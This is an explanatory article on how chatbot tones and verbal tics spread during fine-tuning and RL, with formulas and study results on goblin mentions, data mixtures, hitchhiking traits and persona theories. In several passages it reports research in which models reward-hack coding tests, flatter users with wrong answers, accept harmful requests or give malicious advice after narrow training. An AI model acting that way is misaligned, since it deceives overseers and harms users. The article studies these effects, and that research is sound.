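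It also matters whether other examples contradict the habit. Betley and colleagues cite a study by Wang and others in which emergent misalignment appeared only when insecure code made up at least 75 percent of the mixture. In *Story Imprinting*, 1.7 percent of the stories was enough. One likely reason is that the harmless stories never showed a helper responding well to an insult, so they did not contradict the other 100, whereas secure answers to similar coding requests do contradict insecure ones. Zhang and colleagues' reward model, which learned to prefer lists from a few uncontradicted pairs, also fits this explanation. But the experiments differ in their models, data and tests, and nobody has changed only whether other examples contradict the habit.

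If this account is right, a style's share of the whole dataset is a poor guide to how far it will spread. Its share among examples of the same situation would be a better guide. For instance, if every example of consoling someone is florid, ten thousand plainly written examples about cooking might do little to weaken that style.

The deeper cause is still unknown. Betley and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that the same features inside a model drive many kinds of harmful behaviour, so training that strengthens them through insecure code also makes other harmful behaviour more likely. Even if that is correct, developers can't yet use it to predict which datasets will have broad effects, and the results on insecure code surprised even researchers in the field. There is a more basic gap in the evidence on conversational style, because none of these experiments changed the share of one style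 in the training data and then counted how often that style appeared in unrelated answers.

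## Why does the commonest kind of example become the default?

A model that can't identify what kind of conversation it is in will, on average, predict best by guessing the kind that was most common in training. Google encountered a simple case of this in 2015 while building a tool that suggested email replies.

### "I love you" as a safe bet

Google's Smart Reply offered three short replies to an incoming email, and the user could send one with a couple of taps. According to *Computer, respond to this email* (2015), an early prototype suggested "I love you" in response to almost anything. That phrase, like "Thanks" and "Sounds good", was very common in the training emails, and the prototype defaulted to such phrases when its confidence was low. The engineers had to work this out without reading the emails, because Google's privacy rules forbade it.

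In *Smart Reply*, Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016) describe the version of Google's system for suggesting email replies that the company released. They trained it with the same objective as SFT, on emails and the replies people had sent. For comparison, they ranked a fixed list of replies by how often people sent them, ignoring the incoming email. This ranking put the true reply in the top ten 32 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the neural network. Common replies are therefore a good guess even when a model uses nothing from the incoming email.

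Specific replies had another disadvantage because people word them in so many ways. In a sample of 10 million short replies, more than 40 percent occurred only once. If a model gives a 60 percent chance to some form of "yes, I can come", spread evenly over 200 wordings, each wording gets 0.3 percent. A reply of "I love you" with a 1 percent chance would then rank first, even though some form of yes is sixty times as likely.

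Google's fix was to divide a reply's probability by a measure of how common the reply was overall. Neither account gives the exact formula, but a simple version is

score = log P(reply given message) − α log P(reply)

where α sets the strength of the correction. The table applies it to an email asking to move a call to 3 pm, with made-up probabilities.

| Reply | Probability for this email | Probability over all emails | Score, α = 0 | Score, α = 0.5 | Score, α = 1 |
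|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I love you" | 0.01 | 0.02 | −4.6 | −2.6 | −0.7 |
| "3 pm works" | 0.004 | 0.0002 | −5.5 | −1.3 | 3.0 |
| "3 pm wroks" | 0.00001 | 0.0000001 | −11.5 | −3.5 | 4.6 |

Without the correction, "I love you" ranks first. Any α above 0.2 puts "3 pm works" ahead of it, because that reply is twenty times as likely after this email as after emails in general. But at full strength, the misspelt reply ranks above both because it is so rare after other emails. That may be why Kannan and colleagues used only "light normalization".

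Kannan and colleagues show the correction's effect on replies to the message "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?" It moved "Sure, I'll be there" from eighth place to first, and the generic "Yes!" dropped out of the top ten. All ten replies were still ways of saying yes. The correction reduced overused phrases but not the model's strong bias towards positive replies, which they attribute to the way people write emails. They needed a separate rule to make sure that users could also say no.

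Google could make this correction because Smart Reply chose from a fixed list of replies, and the company could count how often people sent each one. A chatbot's answers are long and nearly always new, so a developer has no such count for whole answers.

### Guessing the kind of conversation

SFT can produce the same effect with a manner of speaking in place of a phrase. Suppose a developer's example answers come in two styles, chatty and plain. For a new request, an ideal guesser would mix the two:

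P(answer) = P(chatty) × P(answer if chatty) + P(plain) × P(answer if plain)

All four probabilities on the right depend on the request. By Bayes' rule, the weight on the chatty style is

P(chatty) = s × c ÷ (s × c + (1 − s) × d)

where s is the chatty share of all the examples, c is how often requests like this one occur among the chatty examples, and d is how often they occur among the plain ones.

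Suppose 90 percent of the training examples are chatty and the rest are plain, and someone asks how to descale a kettle. Requests like this are twice as common among the plain examples as among the chatty ones. The chatty style still has a probability of 0.9 × 1 ÷ (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2), or about 0.82. The request favors a plain answer by two to one, which is not enough to outweigh the nine-to-one majority of chatty examples.

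| How much better the request fits the plain style | Chatty answers if 50% of examples are chatty | If 90% are | If 99% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally well | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 2 times | 33% | 82% | 98% |
| 9 times | 10% | 50% | 92% |
| 100 times | 1% | 8% | 50% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 0.9% | 9% |

The last column shows how much the final few percent matter. Going from 90 to 99 percent chatty raises the odds from 9:1 to 99:1, so a request has to be eleven times as distinctive to get the same chance of a plain answer.

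The formula is also a way of counting similar examples. In the kettle case, it gives 82 percent as the share of similar training requests that had chatty answers. That supports the earlier suggestion that the share among similar examples matters more than the overall share.

An 82 percent chance can turn into near certainty because a chatbot writes one token at a time and its own opening becomes part of the context. If "Great question!" occurs only in chatty examples, then once the chatbot has written those words, the rest of the answer will be chatty too. A chatbot set to choose the most likely token at each step may open this way every time.

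A perfect learner would be unaffected by an overrepresented style wherever the context is clear. The SFT objective is minimized when the model reproduces, for each request separately, the mix of answers found in the examples. If every request containing an error message has a plain answer in the data, a perfect learner answers such requests plainly, however many chatty examples about other things the developer adds. In the formula, c is zero, so the chatty style gets no weight at any value of s.

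Real models differ from this ideal because they use the same weights for every request. Each chatty example changes weights that also produce the answers to error messages, and training may end before the plain examples have fully undone the change. Developers can therefore tell the causes apart by where the chattiness appears. A chatbot that is chatty about kettles may just be making a sensible guess from lopsided data, but if it is chatty about error messages when every similar example was plain, the cause must be how the model learned.

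### How a small reward multiplies a tic

In RL, a style doesn't need a majority to take over. Earlier sections used the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, and a simple case shows where it comes from. Suppose that for some prompt a model uses a tic in a share p of its answers, and the reward gives those answers a bonus b but otherwise scores all answers equally. Let q be the share after training. The average bonus is then bq, and the KL penalty, with weight β, is

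β × [q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

The best q makes the bonus minus the penalty as large as possible. At that point, a tiny increase in q adds exactly as much penalty as bonus, which gives

b = β × [log(q/(1 − q)) − log(p/(1 − p))]

and therefore

q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × e^(b/β)

The bonus multiplies the tic's odds, which are the share of answers with the tic divided by the share without it. With b = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the multiplier is e², or about 7.4. A tic that began in 1 percent of answers, at odds of 1 to 99, ends up in about 7 percent. The table keeps the bonus at 0.2 and varies β and the tic's starting share.

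| KL weight (β) | Odds multiplied by | A 0.1% tic becomes | A 1% tic becomes | A 10% tic becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 0.7% | 7% | 45% |
| 0.04 | 148 | 13% | 60% | 94% |
| 0.02 | 22,026 | 96% | 99.6% | almost 100% |

The same bonus has a barely noticeable effect in the top left of the table and an overwhelming one at the bottom. The result also depends on how common the tic was before RL, which the SFT examples largely determine.

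The formula gives a change only for prompts where the reward applied. For all other prompts b is zero, so q equals p. OpenAI gave its goblin-favouring reward only under the Nerdy prompt, so by this formula ordinary answers should have contained no more goblins than before. The formula also has no term for how many prompts of each kind the developer used. For an ideal learner, a setting's share of the RL prompts would affect how long training takes but not the final result. Any spread beyond the rewarded prompts has to come from the model using the same weights for other prompts.

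While training is still on its way to this optimum, common habits have a further advantage. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) analyses GRPO, an RL algorithm that compares several rollouts for the same prompt. In each batch, a behaviour gains log-weight of

constant × π × A

where π is the fraction of rollouts that contain the behaviour and A is their average advantage, a measure of how far they score above the other rollouts in their group. Suppose a chatbot has two ways of signing off, one in 30 percent of its answers and the other in 3 percent, and both have the same average advantage. The common one gains ten times as much log-weight per batch, so it pulls further ahead. Under the KL formula, both would have grown by the same factor. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from a research group that studies how a model's starting point shapes its RL training,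 uses the phrase "rich-get-richer dynamics".

The *Beam* report compares predictions of this kind with the outcomes of 318 tuning runs, which concerned alignment rather than tone. A behaviour's frequency after SFT helped predict the outcome, but RL could change that frequency dramatically. Predictions improved when they also used the behaviour's advantage under the reward.

GRPO can also magnify a very small bonus. The standard version subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation within the group. If one of eight equally good answers contains a tic that earns an extra b, its advantage is 0.875b ÷ 0.331b, or 2.6, whatever the size of b. A bonus of 0.01 therefore affects the model as much as a bonus of 1 would, as long as nothing else separates the answers. Some developers leave out the division, and most groups of answers differ enough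 in quality to outweigh a small bonus. But on easy requests, where all eight answers are fine, a grader's slightest preference could decide what the model learns.

### Habits that rise without a bonus

A habit can spread in RL even if the reward ignores it. It only has to occur more often in answers that score well for some other reason. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this hitchhiking and describe it with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average of a trait changes between generations. For a trait that can be read off the answer itself, the equation is

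change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s)

where s is how much of the trait an answer has, ω is the answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two tend to be high together. Suppose 10 percent of answers contain a tic, and an update makes each of them 20 percent more likely. The covariance is 0.02, and the tic rises to 12 percent of answers.

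The equation doesn't account for why those answers became more likely. If a developer's best mathematics examples happened to come from a chatty teacher, the model's chatty solutions might be correct more often than its plain ones, and rewarding only correctness would then make the model chattier.

Soubki and colleagues first showed this in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Although the reward depended only on a hidden quality, a trait spread when they made it more common among the better answers and declined when they made it more common among the worse ones.

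In their main experiment with a language model, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They varied how often the hints were right during training, then tested the model on 512 questions with wrong hints.

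| Hints that were right during training | Effect of wrong hints after training |
|---|---|
| No hints, 10% or 25% | Close to none |
| 50%, 75% or 90% | The model followed nearly all of them |

The jump between 25 and 50 percent makes sense because the example question has four options. A random guess is right a quarter of the time, so copying a hint that is right 25 percent of the time is no better than guessing. At 50 percent, copying is right twice as often as guessing, and it was probably more accurate than the small model's own arithmetic. A behaviour's effect can therefore depend on whether it works better than the alternatives, and a developer who tested only 10 and 25 percent would have missed the danger.

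Copying a hint that is often right helps the model earn the reward, so the behavior is more a shortcut than a side effect. The equation's estimates came within 0.033 of the measured changes, but the equation is true by definition for any update, so the match confirms the estimates without showing what caused the changes. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as an accounting method that can't forecast a training run.

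In an experiment closer to real hitchhiking, the researchers trained another small Qwen model on school mathematics and tracked 15 features of its internal activity. Features that were initially more common in correct answers generally rose, those more common in wrong answers generally fell, and those unrelated to correctness ended near where they began. Most of this change was over after the first three to five of the 20 updates, while accuracy was still improving. If verbal tics behave this way, they may settle early in training, when few developers are looking for them. But the researchers didn't identify what the features represented, and some may have helped the model solve the problems.

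In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce a broader framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It breaks down the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can measure what they previously argued about in words. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. The researchers are concerned about one such strategy, reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will score well and does that.

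The LessWrong post *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to prevail over tricks that work in only one environment. The boundary between the two outcomes is almost a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. Variety helps because, if a developer divides the same training among 100 environments, a trick that works in only one gets a hundredth of the reinforcement it would otherwise get, while a strategy that works in all of them gets the same amount as before.

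The reasoning in both works seems to apply to tone, though neither is about it. A joke about tannins suits only the answer about the wine stain, whereas a warm opening or a closing offer of help can go on any answer. If graders like these as much as the joke, training on varied questions should favour them. This would help explain why the best-known tics are so generic, though mentions of goblins are an obvious exception.

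### How much data is enough?

A style can take hold quickly if every training example has it. Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, wanted a model to talk naturally enough for a voice assistant. They had another model write questions based on Wikipedia articles and answer them in a conversational tone, then trained Llama 3.2 1B on 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 9,000 of these pairs. With suitable settings, 100 pairs were enough for more than 90 percent of its answers to pass as conversational. Training went through the data five times in batches of 32, so this took about 16 updates. Adding more data brought diminishing gains, especially beyond 1,000 examples. Models without this fine-tuning had failed to adopt the tone even when the system prompt asked for it.

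Marquardt and Brule counted an answer as "conversational" if it scored at least 60 on the Flesch reading-ease test, which depends only on the length of words and sentences. Short, choppy answers would pass whether or not they sounded like speech. The researchers also tested only the style they had trained, on new questions of the same kind. They didn't test whether the model became chatty when asked for code or a formal letter, so the result shows how quickly a style takes hold but not whether it spreads to other kinds of request.

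All 100 of those examples were conversational, so the study tested the number of examples, not their share. In the mixed datasets described earlier, the share that was enough to have an effect ranged from 0.14 percent, for the reward model's preference for lists, to 75 percent, for the broad effects of insecure code. OpenAI's training on good conduct worked at 5 percent, and The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* adds that health scores rose even when the training included no health or science data. But comparing 5 percent with none doesn't show what 1 or 20 percent would do.

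The mixture formula can account for a range this wide because its result depends on how many similar examples show the opposite behaviour. The hint experiment shows most clearly how an effect changes with the dose, but the dose was how often a behaviour was rewarded, so it offers little guidance on how many examples of a style a developer can safely include.

Testing this for style would take two sets of training runs. In the first, a developer would keep the total at 10,000 examples and raise the chatty share from 50 to 90 to 99 percent, then count chatty answers to requests that fit the plain style slightly, moderately or overwhelmingly better than the chatty one. The earlier table gives the predictions for an ideal guesser, and any chattiness above them would suggest that shared weights were spreading the style. In the second, the developer would keep 1,000 chatty examples and keep adding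 plain answers to similar requests. If the model became less chatty as the chatty share fell, adding plain examples would be enough to fix the problem. If it stayed chatty, the number of chatty examples would matter as well as their share, and the developer would have to remove some of them.

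## What decides whether a learned style stays in its own context?

A model uses the same weights in every context, so a habit can spread beyond the context where it was trained, but how far it spreads varies widely. In October 2026 Zhao and colleagues proposed an explanation, the Persona Hierarchy Model. It assumes that the default persona, the helpful assistant a chatbot plays when nobody has specified a character, influences answers in every context. A system prompt such as "You are a world-weary noir detective" adds a local persona under the default one. In this explanation, a habit spreads if it is trained in a context close to the default, because the training changes the default persona. Training in a context far from the default mostly changes the local persona, so the habit stays there.

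A small experiment shows why a shared persona seemed plausible. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to accept harmful requests when it had no system prompt. After training, it accepted all harmful requests without a system prompt and 26 percent with a system prompt that told it to refuse. The original model accepted none with the same refusal prompt.

### Measuring narrowness

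To compare contexts, Zhao and colleagues define the narrowness of a habit:

narrowness = rate in the training context − average rate in the other contexts

Narrowness is the rate of a behaviour under its training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts, excluding any that explicitly ask for the behaviour. In one case, Qwen3-4B was trained to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". It mentioned them in 56.0 percent of its answers under that prompt and in an average of 39.4 percent under others. The narrowness was low, at 16.6 percentage points, because the habit had spread to most other contexts. Narrowness is also near zero when a model has barely learned a habit, so it should be reported with the two rates used to calculate it.

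### Distance from the default persona

The researchers trained 120 models, one for each combination of two starting models (Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B), four behaviours and 15 system prompts. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, confirming users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems, and reward hacking, which here meant writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. The system prompts included ones for a plain assistant, an amnesiac, an angel and a merchant, as well as a string of gibberish.

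Before this training, they measured how far each prompt moved a model from its default. They ran 10,000 web texts through the model under each prompt and averaged its activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next, at the last token before the answer. For any layer, the distance between a prompt and the default is

distance = 1 − cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two averages. The final figure is the mean over a band of middle layers.

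Habits were generally narrower when the training prompt was further from the default. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama, so distance accounts for roughly half of the variation in narrowness in Qwen and a third in Llama. Rank correlations, which ignore the size of the gaps between prompts, were lower, at 0.60 and 0.47, so a few extreme prompts may explain part of the result. Zhao and colleagues recommend using distance only to rank training contexts. It can suggest which of two prompts will confine a habit better, but not what share of other answers the habit will affect.

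The researchers also used activation patching to find where in the model each habit depends on its context. They replaced some of a trained model's activations with those of the original model and checked whether the habit weakened. For goblin habits that had stayed in their own context, patching the system prompt's tokens greatly reduced mentions of goblins. For the habit that had spread from the "helpful assistant" prompt, patching those tokens had little effect, but patching the fixed tokens that open the assistant's turn had a large effect. Those opening tokens are the same in every conversation, so a habit that depends on them can appear in any conversation.

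*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), a study of ways to tie a trained trait to a special word, reports a similar result. Traits leaked more into answers without the word when training had shifted the model's internal state at the start of its answers. The rank correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.94, but each comparison included only six training methods. Both results are consistent with a shared persona but could also occur without one. If a habit appears regardless of the system prompt, it must depend on other tokens, whether or not those tokens carry a persona.

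### Earlier training can widen the spread

If closeness to the default causes spread, moving a context closer should make later habits spread further. Zhao and colleagues tested this by training models to mention goblins, first with no system prompt and then under a system prompt. The table gives averages for three such prompts.

| Goblin training | Mentions under the second-stage prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
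|---|---|---|
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Second-stage prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Both, in that order | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Adding the first stage cut narrowness from 63.5 points to 4.8. Most of that drop is unsurprising, because the first stage alone had already put goblins into 46.4 percent of answers under other prompts. More notably, the second stage then raised that share by about 22 points, to 68.0 percent, whereas the same training left it at 0.4 percent in a model that had skipped the first stage.

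A fairer test uses a different behaviour in each stage, so the first stage can't directly teach the behaviour measured in the second. After goblin training with no system prompt, the narrowness of sycophancy fell from 20.7 points to 7.4. Narrowness fell for every pair of behaviours tested, though by different amounts.

In another experiment, the researchers first trained Qwen3-4B to give the same answers under a prompt describing a playful mentor as it normally gives with no system prompt. This stage used 8,000 web texts as inputs and taught the model no new habit. The researchers then trained each behaviour under the mentor prompt, as before.

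| First stage | Distance from default | Goblin narrowness | Sycophancy narrowness | Reward-hacking narrowness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Mentor imitates the default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Mentor imitates an angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| An unrelated pair of personas | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

For sycophancy and reward hacking, this is good evidence that closeness to the default matters. Both habits lost nearly all their narrowness when the mentor imitated the default, a larger change than the 8 or 9 points that the unrelated training caused. The goblin habit is a problem for the theory because it stayed almost as narrow as before, even though the mentor's distance from the default fell by 94 percent. The top row also has three very different figures for one prompt at one distance, so how far a habit spreads depends heavily on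 what the habit is.

### Why did ChatGPT's goblins spread?

The playful-mentor prompt is the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, word for word. In the small model, the goblin habit learned under it stayed mostly in that context, with a narrowness of 61.9, but in ChatGPT it spread. The rest of the Nerdy prompt probably doesn't explain the difference. It adds enthusiasm for science and philosophy and calls for playful language, which should move the model further from its default and make the habit narrower.

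Part of the conflict comes from how each team measured spread. OpenAI reported relative growth, whereas narrowness is a difference in percentage points. If mentions elsewhere rose from 0.01 percent of answers to 0.4 percent, that would be a fortyfold increase but would lower narrowness by less than half a percentage point. ChatGPT's mentions of goblins were also heavily concentrated in Nerdy answers.

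Even so, mentions of goblins became more common in ChatGPT's Default setting, and more common still in GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy setting. Earlier training could explain this. If OpenAI saved Nerdy answers and reused them as training examples without the Nerdy prompt, the next model would have learned the habit directly in its default context. The two-stage experiment suggests that later goblin training would then spread widely, even under a distinctive prompt. There was time for this, because mentions had already risen after GPT-5.1, four months before GPT-5.4. But OpenAI has not said whether it kept the prompt with the saved answers. Ordinary assistant tuning can't be enough by itself to make the habit spread, since Qwen3-4B had already gone through it and its goblin mentions still stayed confined to the mentor prompt.

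The type of training may matter too. OpenAI used RL, while Zhao and colleagues taught the goblin habit with SFT. In their one RL experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems under a prompt that described an expert Python programmer. The model learned to cheat in 50 percent of its answers under that prompt, and it cheated at the same average rate under three other prompts, including one that forbade cheating. The behaviour and the prompt also differed from those in the SFT experiments, and every problem named the function that the model could exploit, so this result doesn't prove that RL spreads habits further than SFT does.

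How the goblin examples were written may have helped keep the habit in its own context. Qwen3-4B wrote all of them under the mentor prompt, with an added instruction to include a goblin. The examples were therefore already in the mentor voice, so a model trained on them under the mentor prompt mainly had to learn to add goblins. A model trained under any other prompt also had to learn the voice.

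ChatGPT's other personalities fit the hierarchy theory less well. In a hierarchy, a habit should pass from one local persona to another through their shared default, but goblin mentions grew far more under Quirky and Cynical than under Default. Those two settings may just have brought out a weak default habit, but their similarity to Nerdy could also matter directly. Narrowness can't show whether similarity matters, because it averages all the other contexts.

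### Evidence for a default persona

Zhao and colleagues tested spread only in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, but there is evidence of a default persona in larger ones. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. Each model answered 240 questions under five prompts per role. The researchers averaged each model's activations for each role, then looked for the directions along which these averages differed most.

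The main direction was very similar in all three models. Fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts were at one end, and professional roles such as evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. The default assistant was only 3 percent of the full range away from the professional end, but somewhere in the middle on the other main directions. Lu and colleagues call the line from the average role to the default assistant the "assistant axis".

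Moving a model's activations along the axis changes its behaviour. When the researchers pushed activations away from the assistant end, the model became more likely to claim a human name or birthplace. Pushing harder often produced mystical, theatrical prose, so a model's manner of speaking changes along with its persona. Limiting how far activations could move from their usual range cut harmful answers by nearly 60 percent on prompts that impose a dangerous persona, without lowering scores on tests of ability.

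A model can also leave its default persona without any system prompt. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, requests for help with code or writing kept the models near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and questions about the AI's own nature moved them away. The models' position depended mostly on the user's latest message. Lu and colleagues conclude that tuning "only loosely tethers" a model to its default persona.

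Zhao and colleagues tested only fixed system prompts, but most skews in tuning data concern types of conversation. They leave open whether their result extends to contexts that the conversation itself creates. If their theory holds there too, a style learned while helping with code should spread further than one learned while consoling people. Nobody has tested this prediction, but it would fit the explanation that dense prose in everyday chat came from training on technical work.

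Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer a broader theory of where the default persona comes from. They argue that a base model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that tuning selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In their account, training on an example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request. This explains why training on insecure code leads to malicious advice, and why it doesn't when the user in the training example has asked for insecure code.

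Marks and colleagues also found that the Assistant's preferences seem to affect text outside its own turn. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message about a coin flip, in which heads would mean a harmless probability problem and tails a script for poisoning a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across variants of the test, the base model usually gave the two about equal chances. Marks and colleagues consider "persona leakage" as one possible explanation, in which the Assistant's traits become stronger in everything the model writes. This is close to the shared default persona in Zhao and colleagues' theory. But Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and they don't predict numerically how far a trait will spread.

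Some evidence supports the idea that tuning selects characters that a model already knows. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in Olmo 3's activations that correspond to being evil, sycophantic, impolite or humorous. Usable directions for all but humour appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining, and adding them to the finished chatbot's activations still strengthened the same traits. Humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The researchers call each of these traits a persona but admit that the field has no precise definition of the word. Impoliteness, for example, could just as well be a habit that doesn't belong to any particular character.

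### Spread without a persona

A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve characters, is that many habits depend on the same weights, so strengthening one also strengthens others unless something in the training opposes the change. A style would then spread because training did not teach the model to restrict it to its original context.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found a mechanism of this kind in Gemma 3 12B. They trained the model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. In one task, the model learned to always pick the risky option or always pick the safe one. The researchers then examined how the addition changed the model's activations on a training example and on an unrelated description of the Battle of Trafalgar. It pushed them along nearly the same line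 in both. The training had in effect added a constant push towards a general concept, such as caution, whatever the text was about. Zhao and colleagues also used LoRA, so the habits they trained may have spread in the same way.

A constant push can affect answers differently depending on the prompt. In another of Wang and colleagues' tasks, a constant push was enough to teach the model to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The push changed how the model responded to the trigger. A model may therefore not need a separate local persona to keep a habit in its context.

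*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports similar constant shifts in 33 narrowly trained models with up to 32 billion parameters. The shifts were visible in the first few tokens of unrelated web text. In a model that had learned a preference for cats, they corresponded to words such as "cat" and "kitty". The researchers suspect that the models overfit to an idea shared by all their training examples, and mixing in unrelated data mostly removed the shifts. All of Zhao and colleagues' goblin examples contained a goblin, so the habit may have spread further in their experiments than it would from a company's mixed data.

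Training a model on one habit can also bring out another if earlier training documents linked the two. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on ordinary web text mixed with 1,000 documents about Ducky, a fictional character who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. The model showed neither behaviour afterwards. But when they trained it to explain science like a rubber duck, it also began to discourage friendships. The same training did not have this effect on a model that had not been trained on the documents. Training in other styles of explanation led the model to discourage friendships in at most 4 percent of answers.

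Hahm and colleagues then added documents about a second character, who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. After training only on the rubber-duck style, the model recommended whisky in 64 percent of relevant answers, although no document linked that style to whisky. This is easier to explain as a chain of associated habits than as the model selecting one character, though the model could have merged the two characters. A developer who makes a harmless change of style can therefore bring out an unrelated habit, even if no single document contains both.

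If spread depends on shared weights, it should also follow regular patterns. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic advice on one topic, then tested them on others. The two rates fitted a simple formula:

z(other topic) ≈ a + b × z(trained topic)

where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 98 percent becomes about 2. With a = −1 and b = 0.5, a habit in 50 percent of answers on the trained topic would appear in about 16 percent on the other, and one in 98 percent would appear in about 51 percent.

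For each pair of topics, a line related how often a model showed the behaviour in one topic to how often it did in the other. Nearly the same line fitted models of different sizes and designs. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so the behaviour spread less only because the model had learned it less well. For sycophancy, the two rates were nearly equal: a model that flattered users who asked about law flattered those who asked about money or sport about as often. Sycophancy is closer to a style than bad advice is, so a style may also spread between topics more easily than bad advice does.

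The slope for unsafe advice depended on which layers the researchers trained. Unsafe advice spread less when they trained only the last three layers than when they trained only the first three. An account based on shared weights can explain this, because changes in early layers affect everything that later layers do. But the choice of layers made almost no difference for sycophancy, and neither account explains why.

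One comparison by Zhao and colleagues bears directly on whether characters matter. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to give risky financial advice under four system prompts, only one of which described a character, and then asked it general questions unrelated to finance.

| System prompt during training | Harmful answers under that prompt | Harmful answers under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A session number | 57.1% | 48.8% |
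| A random deployment code | 60.7% | 49.3% |
| A date in 2031 | 60.8% | 40.3% |
| A homunculus, an artificial being made by alchemy | 67.0% | 27.7% |

The character confined the habit best, as the Persona Hierarchy Model predicts. But this result comes from only one character, and a sentence about alchemy probably changes a model's activations more than a session number does. The theory's measure of distance is also based on activations, so an account based on shared weights could make the same prediction. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to compare a character prompt with a meaningless prompt at the same distance from the default. If both confined a habit equally well, personas would not be needed to explain the result.

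## How does a style pass from one model to the next?

A style can pass from one model to the next because developers train new models partly on text that older ones wrote. A developer may reuse a model's rollouts as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples, which is how OpenAI explains the creature words in GPT-5.5's data. It may also train its model on another model's answers, a practice called distillation, as the Olmo team did with replies from GPT-4.1. Finally, people publish AI-written text on the web, and later base models learn from it.

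The first two routes lead into tuning, where 100 examples can be enough to set a tone. The third leads into a far larger body of text, so each AI-written page has less influence, but the developer has less control over how many of those pages it includes.

### When a tic keeps growing

OpenAI describes the first route as a feedback loop, in which answers containing a tic become examples that make the tic more common still. A simple model shows when such a loop gets out of hand. Suppose that a share s of the training data is model-written, and that the tic has a rate of h in the human-written rest. If the tic's rate in the whole dataset is d, the trained model writes it at a rate of a × d. The next dataset then has a rate of

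next d = (1 − s) × h + s × a × d

When s × a is below 1, the tic's rate settles at (1 − s) × h ÷ (1 − s × a). Above 1, it keeps rising. The table uses a human rate (h) of 0.1 percent and s = 0.6. These numbers are illustrative, not measured.

| Rounds of training | Rate in the data, a = 1 | a = 1.5 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.13% | 0.16% |
| 5 | 0.10% | 0.22% | 0.55% |
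| 10 | 0.10% | 0.30% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 0.10% | 0.36% | 11% |
| In the long run | 0.10% | 0.40% | Keeps growing |

With a = 1.5, the tic's rate in the data settles at 0.4 percent, and the model writes the tic in 0.6 percent of its answers. With a = 2, growth would eventually have to slow, since the tic can't appear in more than 100 percent of answers. The developer could also stop the growth by using less model-written data. Cutting s to 0.4 would make the rate settle at 0.3 percent.

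The first column matters most. A model that only imitates its data has an a of 1, and the tic stays at the human rate however many rounds there are. The tic grows only if something, such as a reward or a rater's taste, favours it in each round.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested the loop using only model-written tuning data. They gave Qwen and Llama models one of seven traits, including a mystical, effusive tone they call "bliss". In each round, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the previous model's answers. The traits mostly held steady or faded. With enough examples, bliss lasted for at least 20 rounds without growing.

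Traits rarely grew, and small changes to the setup could stop the growth. A trait of superstitious optimism grew when the researchers started it with 24 examples but almost vanished when they used 26. When they repeated one of the runs that had shown growth ten times with different random seeds, the trait did not grow in any of the repeats. The original run had ended in answers made up mostly of lucky emojis, which a developer would almost certainly notice.

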